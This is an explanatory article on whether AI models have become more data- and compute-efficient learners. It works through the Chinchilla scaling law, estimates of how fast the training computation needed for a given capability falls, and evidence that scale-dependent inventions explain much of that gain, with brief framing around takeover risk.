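# Have AI Models Become More Efficient Learners, and What Does It Mean for Takeover Risk?

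## What it means for a model to learn from less data or less computation

A machine learning model gains its abilities through training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers in a modern language model) until its outputs fit a large body of data. Training uses two main resources, data and computation, and a more efficient learner reaches the same performance with less of one or the other. More efficient learning could change how abruptly very capable systems arrive and how many groups can build them. Both changes could affect the risk of takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against its will.

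Training a model to any fixed level of ability takes less and less computation, yet the leading models train on ever more text, which seems odd if models have become much better at learning. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from language models of 2012 to 2023 that the computation needed halved about every eight months. Meanwhile, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, finds that language datasets are growing 3.7-fold a year. It lists about 370 billion tokens (the words and pieces of words into which developers cut text) for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and 36 trillion, about a hundred times as many, for Alibaba's Qwen3 in 2025. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 used 30 trillion, as The Stack, a technology news site, reported in 2026.

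When a new training method halves the cost of last year's model, developers can also afford to train a better one, and they have mostly chosen to do that. The effect of a more efficient method also depends on whether it saves data or computation.

### Two kinds of efficiency

*Data efficiency*, or sample efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *Compute efficiency* is how little training computation it needs to reach that level. Researchers count this computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations.

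The first definition depends on the unit used to measure data. The unit can be unique text, steps of interaction with a game or simulator, or worked examples of a new task, and progress in one unit may not carry over to another. Ho and colleagues cite work by Dorner (2021) on game-playing and simulated-robot systems, where the best algorithms became twice as efficient in their use of interaction steps every 5 to 18 months. That is a gain in data efficiency, but it isn't evidence about how much a language model learns from a page of text.

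One model can use computation more efficiently than another while using data less efficiently. DeepMind's language model Gopher has 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size that was trained with the same amount of computation on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, which was more than 7 points above Gopher. Chinchilla therefore made better use of the computation, but it had over four times as much text to learn from, and the scaling law below implies that it learned less from each token.

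Most of the measurements concern *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. *Post-training* is the later training on demonstrations, feedback and tasks. Much of it now uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One task may produce hundreds or thousands of attempts, so here too it matters which of the two is counted. In *distillation*, developers train one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model.

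### The Chinchilla scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, the model's average error in predicting held-out text. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, which are all unique text because the training runs used fewer tokens than the corpus contained. $E$ is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since text is never fully predictable. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra error from the model's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra error from limited training data. $A$ and $B$ set how large these extra errors are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

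The published exponents are 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. Because they are small, each term shrinks slowly as size or data grows. Doubling the text cuts the data term by only 18%, and halving it takes about twelve times as much text.

Training computation is roughly $C = 6ND$, about six operations per parameter per token. For a fixed budget a developer therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. Suppose the developer makes the model 1% larger and the text 1% shorter. The size term then falls by about $\alpha$ percent and the data term rises by about $\beta$ percent. The best split is the one at which these changes cancel:

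$$\alpha \cdot \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta \cdot \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

A model at this point is *compute-optimal*. No other split of the same budget gives a lower loss.

The formula's published constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published figure and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding had added to the error. The published constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla at 20. The refit gives about 20, with $\alpha$ at 0.3478 and $\beta$ at 0.3658. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed the original advice on how to divide a compute budget.

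With the refitted constants, we can redo the comparison with Gopher at equal performance. Gopher's size term is about 0.05 and its data term is about 0.13, so it was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on. A compute-optimal model with the same loss would have about 47 billion parameters and be trained on about 890 billion tokens, using half of Gopher's computation and three times its text.

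### Putting a number on a gain

*Software progress* is any reduction in the training computation needed to reach a given capability, whether it comes from better algorithms or better data. Many writers call it "algorithmic progress", which suggests that the reduction comes only from better algorithms.

The usual measure is the *compute-equivalent gain*. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines it for improvements that developers add after the initial training, but the procedure works for any new method. Researchers train one model with the old method and another with the new one, using the same amount of computation $C$ for each. They then estimate the computation $C'$ that the old method would need to match the new model. The gain is $C'/C$, so if the old method would need five times the computation, the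 gain is 5.

The size of an efficiency gain depends on what is being tested. Davidson and colleagues point out that many improvements help only in a narrow domain, whereas more training computation tends to help across domains. Pre-training gains also vary by domain. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the coding-AI company Magic, compares the company's recipe with that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model with public weights. For this one pair of recipes, the gain is 48-fold on private code, 45-fold on recent research papers and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning.

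A training run's *effective compute* is its physical computation multiplied by its compute-equivalent gain over some reference method. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP with a tenfold gain counts as $10^{25}$ FLOP of the reference method. Ho and colleagues calculate effective compute from "effective parameters" and "effective data", and a rise in either raises the total, so a measured fall in computation cannot show whether models learn more from each token. The fit can in principle separate the two parts. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, most of the gain appeared to come from using data better, but the uncertainty was very wide, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

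The gain in effective compute from a new method can also depend on the size of the training run. If the method is ten times better at every budget, one number describes the gain. But a method might be six times better on a small run and a thousand times better on a large one. Such a gain is *scale-dependent*, and any single figure for it holds only for the budget at which it was measured.

It also matters which capability takes less computation to reach. *Catch-up progress* is the fall over time in the computation needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. *Frontier progress* is improvement in the best capability that any model has reached. A new architecture may deliver both, because a developer can use it to match an old model with less computation or to build a better one with the same amount. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate an existing "teacher" model,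 mostly delivers catch-up progress. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, for about 3% of BERT's training computation. That 3% excludes the computation used to train BERT, which had to exist first. A fast fall in the computation needed for last year's abilities is therefore weak evidence about how fast next year's will arrive. Frontier progress is also weak evidence of greater efficiency, since a developer can achieve it just by using much more computation.

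### How far a bigger model can replace data

Larger models need less text to reach a given loss. We can use the scaling law to check directly whether data efficiency depends only on size, so that a large enough model could learn from very little text.

Start from a compute-optimal model and let its size grow without limit, while removing text so that the loss stays where it was. Write $m$ for the size term at the start and $d$ for the data term. Because the model is compute-optimal, $\alpha m = \beta d$, so the two terms together come to

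$$m + d = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right) d$$

As the model grows, $m$ shrinks to nothing. The data term can then rise to take up the whole of that sum, which makes it $(1 + \beta/\alpha)$ times its old value. Since the data term varies as $1/D^{\beta}$, the text can shrink by a factor of

$$\frac{D_{\text{old}}}{D_{\text{new}}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} = \left(1 + \frac{0.28}{0.34}\right)^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

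$A$, $B$ and $E$ have dropped out, and so has the size of the original model. The limit is about 8.5 whether the starting point is a small experiment or a frontier system. For a compute-optimal model that begins with 1.4 trillion tokens, the steps on the way look like this:

| Model size, relative to compute-optimal | Unique text for the same loss | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1,400 billion tokens | 1× |
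| 10× | 374 billion | 2.7× |
| 100× | 233 billion | 17× |
| 1,000× | 192 billion | 137× |
| Infinite | 164 billion | Infinite |

The first tenfold increase in model size cuts the text needed by nearly a factor of four, with a tolerable increase in computation. Further increases in size save little text for the computation they add. In every row below the first, data efficiency rises while compute efficiency falls, the reverse of the step from Gopher to Chinchilla.

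The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a slightly lower limit:

$$\left(1 + \frac{0.3658}{0.3478}\right)^{1/0.3658} \approx 7.1$$

Moving either exponent by one standard error keeps the limit between about 6.6 and 7.8. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel rounds the limit to 10 and uses it to argue that bigger models of the current kind cannot close the gap with human learners.

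The exact figure may be unreliable, because an infinitely large model trained on a finite amount of text is the most extreme imbalance possible between size and data. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found that the formula's errors grow as size and data become more unbalanced, because it treats their effects as independent. The study's alternative formula raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power $k$. The calculation above still works, since $k$ cancels, but the fitted exponents change. On one set of training runs, the limit falls from about 14 to 7.7, and on another it falls from about 8 to 2.7. The correction is probably smaller for the original Chinchilla measurements, where the study found only weak interaction between size and data. The limit is therefore somewhere between a few-fold and perhaps fifteen-fold, far below a thousandfold.

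The calculation bounds only the benefit of enlarging a model while everything else about its training stays the same. The exponents describe one family of architectures, trained in one way on one kind of text. A learner with a different design has different constants, and so does one with a better *prior*, meaning whatever it already assumes or represents before it is trained on the data. The formula also doesn't account for training on the same text several times.

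Even modest changes to the training recipe can change the constants considerably. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens of text, with a much stronger penalty against memorising it. They found an exponent on model size of 1.02, compared with Chinchilla's 0.34. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models then gave a lower loss than their formula predicts for a single model of any size. They studied limited data because, by the estimates they cite, the supply of web text grows about 3% a year, while the computation developers use for pre-training grows fourfold each year.

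### Algorithms, data and scale

The data or computation needed to reach a fixed capability can fall because someone finds a better algorithm, such as a new architecture or a better way of adjusting parameters, or because the training data improve, through filtering, expert demonstrations, or text written by another model. It can also appear to fall because developers train at larger scale, where some existing inventions yield larger gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the effect of scale could be large. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, a small run, a decade of algorithmic progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain, whereas an earlier estimate that ignored scale put it at 22,000-fold.

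Forecasts of risk depend heavily on how much of the past gains came from algorithms, scale and data. One example is the forecast of a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems do the research that improves AI software while the stock of hardware stays fixed. If most past gains came from new algorithms, automated researchers might keep finding more of them. If most came from scale, fixed hardware would probably slow the process down. Largely for that reason, one researcher giving a personal view in Epoch AI's newsletter has come to think an explosion less likely, though still possible. Automated researchers might also be able to build better training tasks without much extra hardware, but nobody has shown how far that could go. Data also spreads easily between developers, and Patel thinks this is why trailing developers stay within months of the leaders.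 They can train on the outputs of a rival's public model, but they can't work out its training tricks from those outputs.

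## The case that required compute falls several-fold a year

Researchers have measured in several ways how fast the computation needed for training falls, and for language models most central estimates are between 3-fold and 20-fold a year. Even the low end of that range would make better software nearly as important as bigger computing budgets. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, the computation used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5-fold a year, while efficiency has improved 2-fold to 6-fold a year.

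### Early measurements in computer vision

Ho and colleagues recount an influential early measurement from 2020 by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who re-implemented public image classifiers and compared the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. Because Hernandez and Brown ran the newer methods themselves against a fixed target, their result depends little on guesses about how much compute other people used. But AlexNet's accuracy was easy to reach by 2019, so the figure is better evidence about matching old results than about progress at the frontier.

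Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) instead fitted a statistical model to the results of many image classifiers. They estimated that the computation needed for a given accuracy halved every 9 months, a 2.5-fold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval, quoted in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is 4 to 25 months, or an 8-fold to 1.4-fold fall each year. They also estimated that most of the gain came from better use of computation rather than better use of data.

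Later work on language models uses two methods. One tracks the least compute used to reach a given score, and the other adds a time term to a scaling law.

### Following the cheapest model at a given score

The first method uses each model's release date, training compute and score on some test. The researcher picks a score, lists every model that reaches it, and keeps only those that used less compute than every earlier model on the list. The researcher then fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time, and the slope gives the yearly fall. If the line drops by 1.2 powers of ten a year, the compute needed is falling about 16-fold a year.

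Aaron Scher applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's estimates and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Each score threshold gave a separate estimate of how fast required compute fell. The median was 16-fold a year, and an average using Scher's subjective weights was about 60-fold. After considering other studies, Scher settled on 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

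The lines for individual thresholds give rates from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, because each is based on only a handful of models. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI and lead author of two of the studies below, gives an extreme example in its newsletter. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. If we treat that as a trend, the computation required falls by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 240 million, every year. This rate is absurd because it extrapolates a difference between two companies' models, released so close together, to a whole year.

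Scher also compared two models from one company, Alibaba, which removes some of that noise. Qwen2.5-72B took about $8.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took about $7.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and did better on the tests. That 11-fold saving equals about 46-fold a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it produced about seven times as much text in completing the index, so some of the compute saved in training is offset by extra compute when the model is used.

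### Adding time to a scaling law

The second method starts from the Chinchilla formula and lets the value of each parameter and each token grow with the date. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues define *effective* parameters and *effective* data as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N (Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D (Y - Y_0)}$$

where $Y$ is the year a model appeared, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $g_N$ and $g_D$ are the yearly growth rates due to better software. The loss is then

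$$L = E + \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

If newer models predict text better than older models of the same size trained on the same amount of data, the fitted growth rates account for the difference. Training compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$, so effective compute grows at $g_C = g_N + g_D$, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every $\ln 2 / g_C$ years. For example, if effective data doubles in a year and effective parameters rise by 41%, effective compute rises 2.8-fold, and the compute needed halves every eight months.

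Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The first version of the paper reported a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

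In the conference version, Ho and colleagues' preferred formula now gives a halving time of 6.1 months for required compute, and the median across the formulas is 7.5 months. The headline estimate is still "approximately every 8 months", but the 90% interval now runs from about 2 to 22 months. That means required compute falls about 3-fold a year by the central estimate, with an interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, though Ho and colleagues doubt the fastest values.

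The estimate is so uncertain partly because developers adopted better methods at the same time as they enlarged their training runs, which makes the two effects hard to separate statistically. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid this problem by first measuring the effect of extra computation when the software stays the same.

They began by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. A single benchmark is informative for only a year or two, since early models fail all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. But successive benchmarks overlap, so a model that took both an old test and a new one links the two. The researchers then related a model's capability $S$ to its training computation $F$:

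$$S = k \ln F + b$$

Here $k$ is the benefit of extra computation and $b$ is the quality of the software. To find $k$, they compared models of different sizes within Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families, since each family shares one training recipe. The average was 0.168. With $k$ fixed, they could calculate $b$ for every model, and among the leading models it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly fall in the computation needed is therefore

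$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

With computation held fixed, a year of software progress adds about 0.3 units of capability, or roughly half the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The result depends heavily on $k$, which comes from only twelve models. LLaMA 2 alone gives a $k$ of 0.20 and a 4-fold yearly fall in required compute, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and a 20-fold fall. A lower $k$ means that extra compute achieves less, so better software must account for more of the observed improvement. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it. When they estimated $k$ from all models at once, the fall was only 2.7-fold. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to use both more compute and better software, so some of the software's effect is mistaken for an effect of compute.

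### The range of estimates

Two other estimates fall near the low end. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker (2025) used another statistical model and estimated about 3-fold a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025 (quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*). His guess has no published derivation, but he can see a leading company's internal results. Anson Ho reviewed most of this evidence in February 2026, and his best guess was 10-fold a year, including post-training.

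| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in training computation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 (images) | Scaling law with time | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law with time | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (90%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scale, $k$ from model families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across families) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
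| Scher, 2025 | Cheapest model at each score, then judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Amodei, 2025 | Informal guess | 4-fold | None given |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Judgement from all the evidence | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The estimates measure somewhat different things. Scher's figure is explicitly about catch-up progress, which distillation speeds up. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, but including them gave nearly the same result, about 5-fold a year. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training, whereas the 2025 estimates include some post-training gains.

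Papers from the second half of 2026 mostly repeat these numbers. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites Ho and Scher for a range of 3-fold to 60-fold. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the organisation's work, lists no new estimate of the overall rate between February and September.

The cost of using models provides a separate check. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, but this partly reflects cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked only at models with public weights and adjusted for hardware prices. They attributed a 3.2-fold yearly fall on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*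 gives the 90% interval as 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. The 3.2-fold figure is for running models rather than training them, so it only loosely supports the similar 3-fold estimate for pre-training.

### A worked comparison: GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

A comparison of individual models avoids most of the statistical machinery. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models with public weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, took almost ten times fewer. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If training ran at 40% of that speed, the smaller model used

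$$210{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15} \approx 3 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

which is about the same as GPT-3. If OpenAI used faster 8-bit arithmetic, the total could be twice as high.

GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and gpt-oss-20b scores 85.3%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, nearly 70 times as much as gpt-oss-20b's. The compute needed to score about 85% therefore fell nearly 70-fold in the 2.4 years after GPT-4, or nearly 6-fold a year. Reaching that score with GPT-3's methods would presumably have taken at least as much compute as with GPT-4's newer ones, so the reduction since GPT-3 is at least 70-fold over 5.2 years, or a little over 2-fold a year. Anson Ho drew a curve through OpenAI's non-reasoning models and got a similar range, from 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

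Longer reasoning before answering explains little of gpt-oss-20b's 41-point lead on this test. At its lowest reasoning setting, the model still scores 80.4%, which preserves about 36 of those points. The use of MMLU is a bigger weakness in the comparison. The exam has been public since 2020, and Epoch AI notes that most benchmarks on which GPT-3 got a meaningful score were nearly solved before GPT-5 appeared. Developers have had years to choose training data that suits such questions.

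### Differences between developers

The formula in the 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this false assumption could distort the result. Suppose that developers with better software gather less text, since they can beat their rivals without it. Models trained on little text will then do surprisingly well, so the fit will underestimate how useful text is, and the exponent $\beta$ will be too small. The researchers divide the yearly shrinkage of the data term by $\beta$ to get the rate of progress, $g_D$, so that rate will be too high. If developers with better software gather more text instead, progress will look too slow.

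Whitfill has some evidence that the error is large. Controlled experiments that hold the software fixed put $\beta$ at about 0.37, but the 2024 fit put it at about 0.04. Taken at face value, this gap means the estimated growth rate is too high by a factor of nine. A 3-fold yearly improvement is a continuous growth rate of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, and dividing that rate by nine gives an improvement of only 13% a year. If that were right, the case for a fast fall would lose its best-known evidence.

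Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass, because the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the language models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or as 93%, depending on whether developers with better software used more data or less, which we don't know.

Differences between developers are large enough to matter. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the computation needed for a given capability differed by up to 61-fold between developers. The objection is much weaker against Ho, Denain and colleagues, who estimated the value of computation within families that share a recipe, and it barely applies to Hernandez and Brown, who reran the methods themselves. Whitfill's own later estimate, with Snodin and Becker, was still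 3-fold a year, although it also relied on observational data.

### Wasteful models at the start of a trend

Scher's method has a different weakness: if the first model to reach a score used more computation than it needed, the next one looks like a breakthrough. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 are two likely examples, since many observers think their developers used vast amounts of computation to make up for less efficient training. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and reached the same score band with far less estimated computation, a difference too large to be explained by a week of software progress.

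Scher reran the analysis without Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. So those two models don't explain the high rate. The shift in the average is still a good reason to prefer the median.

Errors in the computation estimates are harder to rule out. The method keeps only the model that used the least computation at each date, so an underestimate for one model can set the trend, while an overestimate is usually discarded. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200-fold a year because the database had wrong entries for a few models. Scher corrected those, but smaller errors of the same kind probably remain.

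### Tuning to the tests

Newer models may also score well because their developers trained them with particular benchmarks in mind, or because test questions leaked into the training text. Either would make software progress look faster than it is. Anson Ho thinks this should make us only slightly more sceptical, since the improvements carry over to other tasks to some extent. The 2024 study is also somewhat reassuring, because it measured how well models predict ordinary text, which is harder to target in training than a benchmark, and still found that required compute fell about 3-fold a year.

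Some benchmark evidence is harder to reconcile with a fast fall. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best scores developers reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, using evaluations of about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six tasks, the upper limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones, with an error below 2%. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising. If required compute were falling several-fold a year for every ability, the limit should rise on all six tasks, except where scores are already near the maximum. The fall is probably steep in some areas, such as mathematics, and much slower in others, so a single average can mislead.

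### Missing post-training

Developers publish little about how much compute they use for post-training, which can bias the estimates in either direction. Studies limited to pre-training miss the gains from post-training. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that the gains from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests were equivalent to about a 10-fold reduction in required compute. Anthropic has put post-training progress at 3-fold a year, though it called the figure informal and gave no reasoning. If pre-training and post-training each reduced required compute 3-fold a year, together they would reduce it 9-fold a year, close to Anson Ho's best guess.

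A study that counts the gains from post-training but not the computation behind them will underestimate how much computation new models require. Scher left out post-training computation, judging it to be under 10% of the pre-training total for the vast majority of the models, with exceptions such as Grok 4. That was reasonable for most models of 2023 and 2024, but it becomes less so as developers devote more of their computation to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch expected later models to use more as OpenAI learned to scale post-training. Estimates for recent models will need figures that developers mostly don't publish.

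### A saving in computation, not in data

Required compute probably still falls several-fold a year, despite serious biases in the estimates. The biases differ from study to study, and some make progress look too slow. The true rate would be below 2-fold only if fits to text prediction, combined benchmark scores and comparisons of individual models all overestimated progress. The evidence is much weaker for distinguishing 3-fold from 20-fold, and the higher estimates depend more on catch-up progress and on benchmarks that developers can target.

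None of these rates measures data efficiency. As Ho and colleagues acknowledge, their method can't distinguish better text from better use of the same text. Compute efficiency and data efficiency can also diverge widely. With the same computation, gpt-oss-20b gets a far better score than GPT-3, but it processed far more text to do so. Only 3.6 billion of its parameters are active for any one token, so $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP would have covered roughly 14 trillion training tokens, including any repeats. That is nearly fifty times the roughly 300 billion that GPT-3 processed in training, which was less than its full dataset.

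## The case that scale and a few inventions explain most of the gain

Language models' designs have changed less than one would expect if the compute needed to reach a given capability fell several-fold every year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. His best guess is that software efficiency improves 10-fold a year, which would make the newer model's software about a million times as efficient. That seems crazy to him because the two designs are so similar. One possible explanation is that a few inventions save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Developers greatly enlarged their runs after adopting these inventions, so the measured gain would have kept growing even when nobody invented anything new.

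### Removing improvements one at a time

The main evidence for this explanation comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. They revised it in November 2026, and the new figures differ from those cited in most commentary.

Gundlach and colleagues first experimented on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models. For each token, it draws on all the earlier tokens at once. The researchers replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

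Most components made little difference. Replacing AdamW, the usual algorithm for adjusting parameters, with a simpler one raised the computation needed 1.67-fold. Using an older way of marking each token's position raised it 1.44-fold, and changing the schedule for the size of the adjustments changed it by less than 5%. Moving the step at which each layer rescales its internal numbers had the largest effect, 1.87-fold.

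The combined gain was smaller still. Four of the changes made since 2017 should give a 3.55-fold gain if their separate effects multiply, but a model with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as a model with none. The researchers also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold advantage for the Transformer, but they measured only 7.9-fold. They suggest that old components worked better alongside other old components. If so, testing parts by removing them one at a time overstates what each contributes.

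Some improvements are hard to test at this size, so the researchers took estimates from other studies: 2-fold for *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

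### Gains that grow with the training run

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. For each design they fitted the best loss at each compute budget $C$ to

$$L = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where 1.9 is the estimated loss of a perfect predictor. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast extra computation reduces the rest of the loss. It came out at 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for a 2017-style Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers therefore improve at nearly the same rate, while the LSTM falls further and further behind. At a loss of 5.3 the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much computation as the modern Transformer, and at a lower loss it needs 29 times as much.

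We can work out how quickly the gap widens. Suppose a Transformer trains with computation $C_T$, and an LSTM needs $C_L$ to reach the same loss. Setting the two formulas equal gives

$$\frac{C_L}{C_T} \propto C_T^{\,\alpha_T/\alpha_L - 1} = C_T^{\,0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx C_T^{\,0.39}$$

If the exponents were equal, the power would be zero and the gain would be the same at every budget. Here, each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP that the researchers use for 2023 is seven tenfold increases above these small runs, enough to turn an 8-fold advantage into one of several thousand.

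The other scale-dependent change is the Chinchilla correction. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a compute budget that put most of any increase into larger models rather than more text. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that model size and text should grow at similar rates. The earlier rule wasted little compute in small runs, but the waste grows with the budget. According to a formula from Gundlach and colleagues, correcting it reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at $10^{20}$ FLOP, 3.7 at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ and 46 at $10^{25}$.

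That formula uses the published Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues found to be inaccurate. With their refitted constants, the saving at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP is about 2.4-fold. This would attribute some of the correction's share of the gain to the Transformer instead, without changing the total much.

| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
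| LSTM to Transformer, using the 2020 rule | 352-fold | 72% |
| Correcting the 2020 rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, measured on a log scale because the gains multiply. The total reconstructed gain is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold estimate. The remaining factor could come from better data, many small inventions or an error in the exponents.

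### How the rate depends on the reference model

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method we compare with. A developer could train the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and change only the amount of computation. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM would then grow 63% a year. The exponents above imply that rate if training runs grow about 3.5-fold a year, since $3.5^{0.39} \approx 1.63$. After five years the gain would be more than 11 times what it was at the start. The gain over an ordinary Transformer would stay at 2-fold, so its growth rate would be zero.

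Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first shows how badly an LSTM would do at today's budgets. The second is the relevant one for judging whether researchers are still finding better methods, because a long series of rapid gains over an old baseline doesn't guarantee any gain over current models.

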